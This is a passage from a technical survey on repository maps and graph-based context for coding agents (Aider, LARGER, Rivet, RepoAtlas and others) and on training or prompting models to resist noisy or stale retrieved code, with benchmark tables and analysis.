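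The factor of 50 for files in the chat has less effect than its size suggests. PageRank divides a file's rank among its links in proportion to their weights, so multiplying every link from `cli` by 50 leaves each link's share unchanged. The factor matters only relative to the weak links that Aider adds from a file to itself for definitions that no file uses, and this example omits those links. Files in the chat affect the map mainly because the random jumps, and the rank of files that refer to nothing, go to them instead of spreading evenly. This more than doubles the score of `load_report` in the last column. The map leaves out `cli` itself, since the model already has its full text.

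The default budget is about 1,000 tokens, or up to eight times as much when no file is in the chat. Suppose the budget is 1,024 tokens, the project has 300 ranked definitions, and each takes 16 tokens to print. Aider first tries 40 definitions, which take 640 tokens. It then tries 170 and 105, which are too many, and stops at 72. These take 1,152 tokens, which is 12.5% over budget, but Aider accepts any map within 15% of the target.

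### Links instead of resemblance

A text search compares the question with every chunk, whereas Aider's map depends mainly on how files refer to each other. The question affects the map only through the names of functions, classes and files it mentions. A question about how to "stop a download that keeps failing" may share no words with `fetch_with_retry`, but the map will still include the function if enough of the project calls it. Two questions that mention no names from the code produce the same map, even if one is about downloads and the other is about invoices.

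A signature also carries less noise than a whole function. It contains the name, the arguments and sometimes the types, which are what a caller needs. The body of `upload_with_retry` adds a loop, error handling and local variables, which a model could copy into code for another purpose. Declaration chunking also leaves out function bodies, and it did well at code completion. But a model can't tell a working function from a buggy copy by the signature alone.

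### Agents that search a graph

Most open-source coding agents don't use a repository map. Of the 13 that Rombaut examined, eight give the model general search tools such as grep and let it decide where to look. Only Aider ranks code with PageRank, and its model has no search tools. Keyword search reads the current files and works on configuration files as well as code. But if the cause of a bug is two calls away from the function named in the bug report, the agent has to follow those calls itself and may read a lot of irrelevant code on the way.

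*LARGER* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's keyword search and adds to its results. When a search matches a function, LARGER finds that function in a graph of the repository and lists up to ten related pieces of code, such as its callers or tests. It leaves out low-confidence links.

The LARGER paper reports results on LocBench, where an agent has to name the files that need changing to resolve an issue. With GPT-5.2, the first five files LARGER named included all the necessary ones for 87.0% of issues, compared with 74.1% for OpenAI's agent Codex using the same model. LARGER took an average of 60 seconds per issue, and Codex took 129. On MuLocBench, a harder set whose issues involve several files, LARGER scored 55.7% and Codex 50.0%, while average token use was 353,000 for LARGER and 522,000 for Codex. Without the related code from the graph, LARGER's MuLocBench score was 48.2%.

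Two older graph-based agents, CoSIL and LocAgent, scored 68.2% and 65.3% on LocBench, lower than Codex without a graph. The researchers conclude that how graph information reaches an agent matters more than access to a graph. LARGER's gains over Codex were smaller on tasks that go beyond finding files. It scored 5.6 points higher at writing tests (about five tasks in 90) and 2.4 points higher at answering questions about a code base (about three questions in 124).

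Codebase-Memory stores a graph of the project in a database and gives the agent 14 tools for querying it, including one that traces chains of calls. In *Codebase-Memory*, Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues (2026) compared this agent with one that reads and searches files, using Claude Opus 4.6 for both. They asked 12 kinds of question about 31 repositories, each in a different language.

| Average per question | Graph tools | Reading and searching files |
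|---|---|---|
| Answer quality (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Tool calls | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Tokens | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |

The graph agent used a tenth of the tokens but gave worse answers, even though the benchmark paired each kind of question with one of the graph agent's tools. The agent did as well or better in 19 of the 31 languages on questions about which functions have the most callers. The first author graded all the answers, so the quality scores are less reliable than the token counts.

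*Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the context before the agent starts work. It first selects six files by combining a keyword ranking, a ranking by meaning, and PageRank over the project's imports. It then follows links from these files to the functions they use, the code that calls them, and related configuration. If space is tight, it shortens a snippet to its signature or a brief summary before dropping it. The table shows how many generated functions passed their tests when DeepSeek-V3.2 was limited to 4,000 tokens of context.

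| Context | DevEval (%) | RepoExec (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary similarity search | 49.6 | 36.9 |
| Rivet | 59.9 | 49.0 |
| Rivet, without priorities or shortening | 55.6 | 40.6 |
| Rivet, without following links | 38.4 | 29.6 |
| Rivet, with starting points chosen only by similarity | 31.0 | 25.6 |

Rivet did much worse than the ordinary search when its starting points were poorly chosen. The researchers suggest that following links from the wrong files fills the budget with code connected to those files. Following links therefore makes the first search more important. Rivet also limits how much of the budget each kind of code can use, so the version that follows no links may have done badly partly because it left part of the budget unused.

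Removing the priorities and the shortening had a smaller effect, averaging 2.9 points across four models and both benchmarks. This is the closest test here of replacing function bodies with signatures, but it also changed the order of the snippets.

With better context, a smaller model also passed more tasks than a larger one, at lower cost. GPT-5 mini with Rivet passed 64.9% of DevEval's 1,825 tasks for $2.08 in total, while GPT-5 in a standard agent without Rivet passed 58.9% for $7.79. On RepoExec, the smaller model passed 49.3% for $0.21 and the larger one 47.3% for $1.35.

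RepoAtlas (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updates its map while the agent works. It gives the model a drawing of up to 15 parts of the code and the links between them, with a text list of their names and locations. It redraws this view when the agent's reading moves beyond it, then switches to text alone once the agent starts editing. The researchers compared it with plain mini-SWE-agent on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, running each set-up three times.

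| Model | Solved, plain agent (%) | Solved, RepoAtlas (%) | Input tokens per issue, plain agent | Input tokens per issue, RepoAtlas | Cost per issue, plain agent | Cost per issue, RepoAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.8 | 63.1 | 1,011,000 | 909,000 | $0.419 | $0.379 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 695,000 | 647,000 | $0.015 | $0.014 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 693,000 | 630,000 | $0.112 | $0.107 |

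The gains are modest, but all three models solved more issues at a lower cost. In one case, a report about the mathematics library SymPy mentioned the function `sqf_list`, and a text search found four functions with that name in three modules, none of which was the one to repair. The first view showed where each function belonged, so the agent could find the right module and follow the calls to the faulty helper. The agent solved the issue in all three runs, while SeeRepo, a rival system that draws views only on request, did not solve it in any.

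### One agent and five views of the code

In most of these comparisons, the systems differ in more than the map. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, isolated the map's effect more closely. They used the same agent throughout, Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and changed only the map it could query, along with instructions for using it. They tested five views:

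- The syntax tree shows which functions and classes each file contains.
- The call graph shows which functions call which.
- The dependency view shows which files import which.
- The documentation view searches comments, descriptions and signatures, and has no links.
- The hybrid view combines the other four.

All five begin with a BM25 search. The views with links then use a method related to PageRank to rank the code around the matches. The agent kept its ordinary tools for reading and searching files. The four tasks were to find the file responsible for a fault in the Linux kernel, repair issues from SWE-bench Pro, write tests that reproduce a bug, and patch security flaws. The tables show success rates and average tokens per task.

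| View | Faulty file in first ten (%) | Tokens | Issues repaired (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 1,008,000 | 49.0 | 3,116,000 |
| Syntax tree | 75.7 | 755,000 | 50.6 | 2,451,000 |
| Call graph | 77.0 | 683,000 | 46.2 | 2,311,000 |
| Dependencies | 75.7 | 628,000 | 49.4 | 2,407,000 |
| Documentation | 77.0 | 663,000 | 44.3 | 2,533,000 |
| Hybrid | 82.9 | 611,000 | 50.6 | 2,590,000 |

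| View | Tests that reproduce the bug (%) | Tokens | Security flaws patched (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 1,672,000 | 28.9 | 684,000 |
| Syntax tree | 45.3 | 1,772,000 | 25.3 | 656,000 |
| Call graph | 37.9 | 1,687,000 | 34.3 | 614,000 |
| Dependencies | 42.9 | 1,771,000 | 31.9 | 651,000 |
| Documentation | 47.2 | 1,824,000 | 31.3 | 698,000 |
| Hybrid | 47.8 | 1,872,000 | 29.5 | 658,000 |

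Maps helped most when the task was only to find code. With the hybrid view, the agent found the faulty file in 17 cases that the plain agent missed, and missed none that the plain agent found. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent with the hybrid view also used 39% fewer tokens, because the map returned the relevant code directly and the agent rarely had to open a file.

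On repair, the maps cut token use by 17–26% but made little difference to how many issues the agent solved. For every view, the most common failure on issues that the plain agent solved was an incorrect edit to the right files. On test writing, every view used more tokens than the plain agent.

The call graph's lead on security flaws could be due to chance. The agent with the call graph solved 18 cases that the plain agent failed, and failed nine that the plain agent solved. By a sign test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A real advantage is still plausible, because reports of these flaws often list the chain of calls that led to a crash, and a call graph helps the agent follow it.

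The researchers ran each task once per view and measured tokens rather than money. Fewer tokens did not always mean less time. Repairs took about 200 seconds with a map and 269 without, but finding faults and patching security flaws took longer with a map. In the repair task, the agent had to query the map before it could read files, so some of the saving may come from that rule rather than the map.

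Aider's own map did poorly in a direct comparison. In *CodeNib*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 different kinds of context for 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 56 issues with Aider's map and 66 by exploring on its own. It solved 79 when it started with code found by CodeNib, the researchers' search system, and the software removed that code from the prompt after the agent first read a source file. This last method solved the most issues because more runs submitted a patch before the budget ran out. The result is evidence against giving Aider's map to an agent that can search, but the study didn't test the map within Aider, whose model can't search for itself.

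### Where maps fail

A map can favour central code that has nothing to do with the question. A logging helper that every file calls ranks high in Aider's map even when the developer asks about invoices. For some of the nine kernel faults that the plain agent found and the call graph missed, the graph contained the faulty code but ranked it below heavily connected helpers. Similarly, when the dependency view used more tokens than the plain agent on repair, it was usually because a generic name had brought in unrelated imports.

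Maps also miss links that exist only when the program runs. In another SymPy issue, the error message pointed to `blockmatrix.py`, but the fix belonged in a function in `matexpr.py` that the program registers at runtime. RepoAtlas's graph had no link between the two. In eight runs with three models, the agent never opened `matexpr.py`, and each update of the view focused on the same wrong area. An agent without a graph eventually reached the file and solved the issue in one run. Vogel and colleagues report that their graph also omits C macros and calls whose target the program chooses at runtime. On a macro-heavy C project, the graph agent scored 0.58 and the agent that read files scored 1.00.

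An out-of-date map can contain the same wrong signatures as an out-of-date index. Updating only the changed parts of a graph is faster than rebuilding it, but the results can differ. In one test, Yu and colleagues' update method finished without an error on all 24 code changes but matched a full rebuild on only 13. Aider rereads changed files when it builds a map, but according to Docs.rs, it reuses the last map if that map took more than a second to build and the budget, the list of files and the names mentioned haven't changed. The map of a large project could therefore be missing a changed signature.

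Even an up-to-date map can include deprecated code. Aider matches references to definitions by name alone. If an old copy of `fetch_with_retry` remains in another file, every call to the function adds as much to the old copy's score as to the current one's. The map may then show both signatures without indicating which one the callers use.

A view can also be correct but no longer relevant to what the agent is doing. When Zhang and colleagues kept RepoAtlas's first view throughout a task, Qwen3.6 solved 58.4% of issues, compared with 60.8% with no view. Redrawing the view after every step lowered the rate further, to 51.0%, perhaps because the agent had no time to use one view before the next replaced it.

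Agents may also ignore a map they have to ask for. In the same experiments, agents using SeeRepo obtained a view in only 40.5% of tasks. LARGER avoids this by adding related code to searches the agent already makes, and RepoAtlas always supplies the first view. But skipping the map can be the right choice. In one kernel fault task, the report named the faulty file, and the plain agent found it in a few steps. The agent with the documentation view kept querying the map about the file after finding it, and used 27.7 times as many tokens to reach the same answer.

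## Making the model more resistant to noise

Filters and repository maps can both let the old definition of `fetch_with_retry` into the prompt. The remaining option is to change how the model uses the retrieved text. Researchers have mostly tried this by training models on noisy prompts or by changing the prompt. Switching off attention heads might also help, but the experiments on this did not include code.

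### Building a noisy training set

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) introduced the fine-tuning method that most later work adapts. They argued that ordinary training does not include retrieved passages, so it is unsurprising that irrelevant ones mislead a model. For example, Llama-2-13B could name the actor who plays Jason in the series *General Hospital*, but answered wrongly after reading about an actor called Jason who plays someone else.

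The researchers took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and added one passage to each. The passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a result from around ninth place, or the top result for a different question. The correct answer stayed the same whichever passage the model saw. The researchers made similar sets for two kinds of multi-step question. The table shows the resulting model's average gain, in points, over two models with simpler training.

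| Passage in the test prompt | Gain over training without passages | Gain over training on top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Adding bad passages to the training data made almost no difference when the search worked well, but it helped when the passage in the prompt was random. In that case, the model did about as well as one trained and tested without passages. With the top search result in the prompt, the trained model answered 45.7% of Natural Questions items correctly, while a larger model with 70 billion parameters and without this training answered at most 42.4%. Without retrieval, the larger model was 4.3 points ahead.

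If every training prompt contains the gold passage, the model can always succeed by copying from the prompt, and it never learns what to do when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the gold passage and four distracting ones in a share *P* of the training prompts, and only distracting passages in the rest. The target answer is correct in both cases, so the model has to recall it when the gold passage is missing.

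The best value of *P*, the share of training examples that include the gold passage, ranged from 40% to 100% across three sets of general questions, so leaving out gold passages does not always help. The test prompts always included the gold passage, which may have favoured high values. Memorising answers is also risky for code that changes. A model trained when an argument was called `retries` may keep using that name after developers rename it.

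RAFT is one of the few training methods that researchers have tested on API documentation. In the tests, Llama-2-7B had to write API calls that load models from three online collections.

| Training | Documentation in the prompt | Hugging Face (%) | Torch Hub (%) | TensorFlow Hub (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Questions and answers | No | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
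| Questions and answers | Yes | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT | Yes | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |

Giving documentation to the model that had trained without it lowered its scores, by 26 points on TensorFlow Hub. Training with RAFT removed that loss. But on two of the three collections, the RAFT model scored at most 0.3 points more than the model that had memorised the answers and saw no documentation. On those two collections, RAFT stopped the documentation from lowering scores but did not make it useful.

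### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the most misleading passages make better training material. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 Natural Questions items with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results, and another used reranked results. In the third, half the prompts had one relevant passage and the four passages with the highest distracting effect, and the other half had five highly distracting passages. The test prompts were an even mixture of all three types.

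| Training passages | All questions (%) | Relevant passage in the prompt (%) | No relevant passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3 | 56.7 | 12.8 |
| Search results | 46.9 | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Reranked results | 47.0 | 63.2 | 19.9 |
| Hard distractors | 49.4 | 59.8 | 32.0 |

Hard distractors gave the best overall score, and nearly all of their advantage came from prompts without a relevant passage. The researchers suggest that those prompts left more room for improvement. A distractor does limited harm when the right passage is also present, but it is much more likely to cause an error when the model has only its parametric knowledge to rely on.

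The cost was 3.4 points on prompts with a relevant passage, compared with training on reranked results. One plausible reason is that a model that has seen so many misleading passages relies less on good ones too. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the search. If a share *p* of prompts contains a relevant passage, hard distractors are the better choice when

$$12.1\,(1-p) > 3.4\,p,$$

which means when *p* is below about 78%. The scores imply that *p* was about 63% in this test. A company whose search nearly always finds the right passage would do better with reranked results, assuming that the accuracies in the table carry over.

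The gains carried over to other questions. On TriviaQA, the model trained on hard distractors scored 82.0%, compared with 79.4% after training on reranked results and 73.5% without training. On PopQA, it scored slightly lower than the model trained on reranked results, but the difference could be due to chance. However, trained models generally did best on test prompts built like their training prompts. A third of the test prompts contained deliberately chosen distractors, so the advantage may be smaller with an ordinary search.

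This training might also encourage a model to guess about private code, because every example rewarded an answer, even if no passage supported one. Rewarding an answer works for quiz questions because the model often knows it. A model that has never seen `fetch_with_retry` can only guess its arguments, and the experiment did not test that case.

### Stronger models gain less from elaborate training

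*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares several training recipes on an older and a newer model. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over four sets of general questions, with five ordinary search results in each test prompt.

| Training | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| Gold passage, or the top result if the search found none | 39.34 | 46.01 |
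| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Any one of the search results | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Mixture used by Yoran and colleagues | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| Passage from another question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 |

IRM, the most elaborate method in the table, adds a penalty when the model does better with some kinds of passages than with others. It beat training on an arbitrary search result by 5.7 points on the older model but did 1.4 points worse on the newer one. Ding and colleagues conclude that powerful models need only simple training. They also found that models of up to 3 billion parameters learned more from gold passages, while larger ones learned more from arbitrary search results.

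Even the simplest training raised the newer model's score by more than 11 points. Some of that gain must come from learning the expected form of the answer, since exact match gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence. The untrained Llama-2's score of 2.21% is hard to explain without this mismatch in form.

These results seem to conflict with the gains from hard distractors, but Ding and colleagues tested only ordinary search results. The two studies suggest that a company should first train its model on results from its own search, and add hard distractors only if its users often encounter them.

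### Reinforcement learning for code completion

Fine-tuning gives the model one correct output to imitate, while in reinforcement learning the model writes several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train IntentCoder, which completes single lines of Python and Java. The training prompts deliberately include noise, which is code from modules that the file uses only after the line to be completed.

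For each prompt, the model writes a short note on what the developer seems to want, followed by the next line. It does this six times. Training then compares each attempt's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_6)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_6)}.$$

Attempts with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* become more likely. The main part of the reward is (1 + *F*) × *E*, where *E* measures how closely the attempt's characters match the correct line and *F* is the F1 score for identifiers, such as function and variable names. The reward also includes small bonuses for using the right format and writing a single line of code.

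Suppose the correct line is `fetch_with_retry(url, max_attempts=3)`. An exact copy earns (1 + 1) × 1 = 2. The stale call, with `retries=3`, has two of the three identifiers right and an *E* of about 0.7, so it earns about 1.2. An all-or-nothing reward would give it zero. Partial credit lets the model learn from near misses, but if all six attempts are wrong, the stale call may well score above the group's average, and training will then make the model more likely to produce it.

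The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CrossCodeEval-Java, a set of 2,139 completion tasks that need code from other files. Each prompt contained the first five snippets from one of two searches. They scored the completions by exact match.

| Training | BM25 (%) | Embedding search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.33 | 15.71 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.87 | 20.35 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match as reward | 13.18 | 22.02 |
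| IntentCoder | 15.33 | 26.79 |

Training the model and improving the search helped about equally. Training added 5.0 points with BM25, and switching to embedding search added 5.4 without training. Doing both added 16.5 points, well over the sum of the separate gains. A likely reason is that embedding search finds more of the definitions a completion needs, and the trained model makes better use of them. Training can't supply a private definition that the search missed, and with BM25 the trained model still failed to match about 85% of the lines.

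These scores measure more than resistance to noise, because untrained models often wrote several lines when the task called for one, and training corrected that. Another test, on 3,000 Java lines from the RepoBench benchmark, isolates the harm somewhat better. The untrained Qwen model completed 631 lines correctly from the open file alone, but got 128 of those wrong once the prompt included code from other files. With the same extra code, IntentCoder got 58 of the 631 wrong, compared with 105 after ordinary fine-tuning and 54 after reinforcement learning with the simpler reward. The special reward improved completions overall, but by this measure it did not make the model more resistant than the simpler reward did.

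Dai and colleagues trained only models of about 7 billion parameters and did not run the completed code. They also did not test stale snippets, so it is unknown whether their training would make a model prefer `max_attempts` when the prompt contains both definitions.

### Changing the prompt

Developers often can't train the model they use, but they can name the intended API or version in its instructions. This helped strong models recover from stale snippets in the early trials by Weng and colleagues. Weng and colleagues give no success rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. To name the right argument, the developer must already know it. A version number is easier to supply, but it helps only if the model can tell which snippet belongs to that version.

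Another option is to make the model quote the passage it relies on, so that the developer can check the source. RAFT trains models to do this as part of a written explanation. Removing the explanations from training lowered the score from 35.28% to 25.62% on HotpotQA and from 74.00% to 59.07% on the Hugging Face calls, but raised it slightly on Torch Hub. Zhang and colleagues did not test the quotations separately from the reasoning, or measure the effect of asking for quotations only in a prompt. An accurate quotation from the stale definition would also still support the wrong call. When Ru and colleagues told models to stay faithful to the passages and avoid noise, the answers became more faithful but also repeated more errors from the passages.

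Adding retrieved passages to the examples in a prompt can lower a model's score. Yoran and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B a few solved questions, followed by the real question with a top search result. The model scored over 2 points less on average when the solved questions also came with top search results than when they came with no passages. The researchers suggest that the examples with passages taught the model to rely on passages too much.

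A check on the finished answer worked better. The model answered once with the passage and once without it, and a small second model judged whether the passage supported the first answer. If not, the system used the second answer. This prevented retrieval from lowering accuracy, but it discarded many useful passages. The check would not catch a call based on a stale definition, because that definition supports the call.

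### Putting passages in the reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes as they work through a problem. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to extend this to errors in retrieved text. Their method, Passage Injection, moves the passages from the user's question to the model's reasoning, along with an instruction on how to use them. The model then continues the reasoning from there. In one example, a passage placed Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeated the error when the passage was in the question and corrected it when the passage was in the reasoning.

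The researchers also moved only the instruction, to separate its effect from that of the passages. The table shows average F1 scores on four sets of factual questions with five BM25 results.

| Model | Passages in the ordinary position | Only the instruction in the reasoning | Passages in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.45 | 38.60 | 40.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.29 | 40.19 | 41.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.56 | 39.77 | 43.41 |
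| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.63 | 43.55 | 43.84 |

Passage Injection helped all four models, and the smallest gained most. But for the two smaller models, the instruction alone produced more than three quarters of the gain. Placing the passages in the model's reasoning was clearly necessary only for Qwen3-32B. The method also shortened outputs, roughly halving them for Qwen3-32B, and did not lower scores when every passage was a gold one.

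Tang and colleagues report improvements with random passages and with passages that contained a deliberately false answer. In the second test, a model could do well by relying on what it learned in training instead of the text. That would be a mistake when the documentation is right and what the model learned is out of date, as it often is after a library changes. Tang and colleagues did not test the method on code, and it works only if the developer's software can write into the model's reasoning.

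### Permission to abstain

A prompt can also instruct the model to indicate when the passages don't contain the answer. This can prevent invented arguments, but it also reduces the number of correct answers. In one of Mazuryk and colleagues' set-ups, Llama 2 refused to answer about 23% of questions, even though the prompt always included the gold passage.

Suppose that permission to abstain prevents ten wrong answers in every hundred questions but also loses five correct ones. These numbers are invented, and the studies above did not measure refusals on code. With these numbers, permission to abstain is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than half as much as getting a correct one. That is more likely for a private function, where a made-up argument can take an hour to debug, than for Python's standard library. Permission to abstain is unlikely to help with the stale definition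 of `fetch_with_retry`, because that passage appears to contain the answer.
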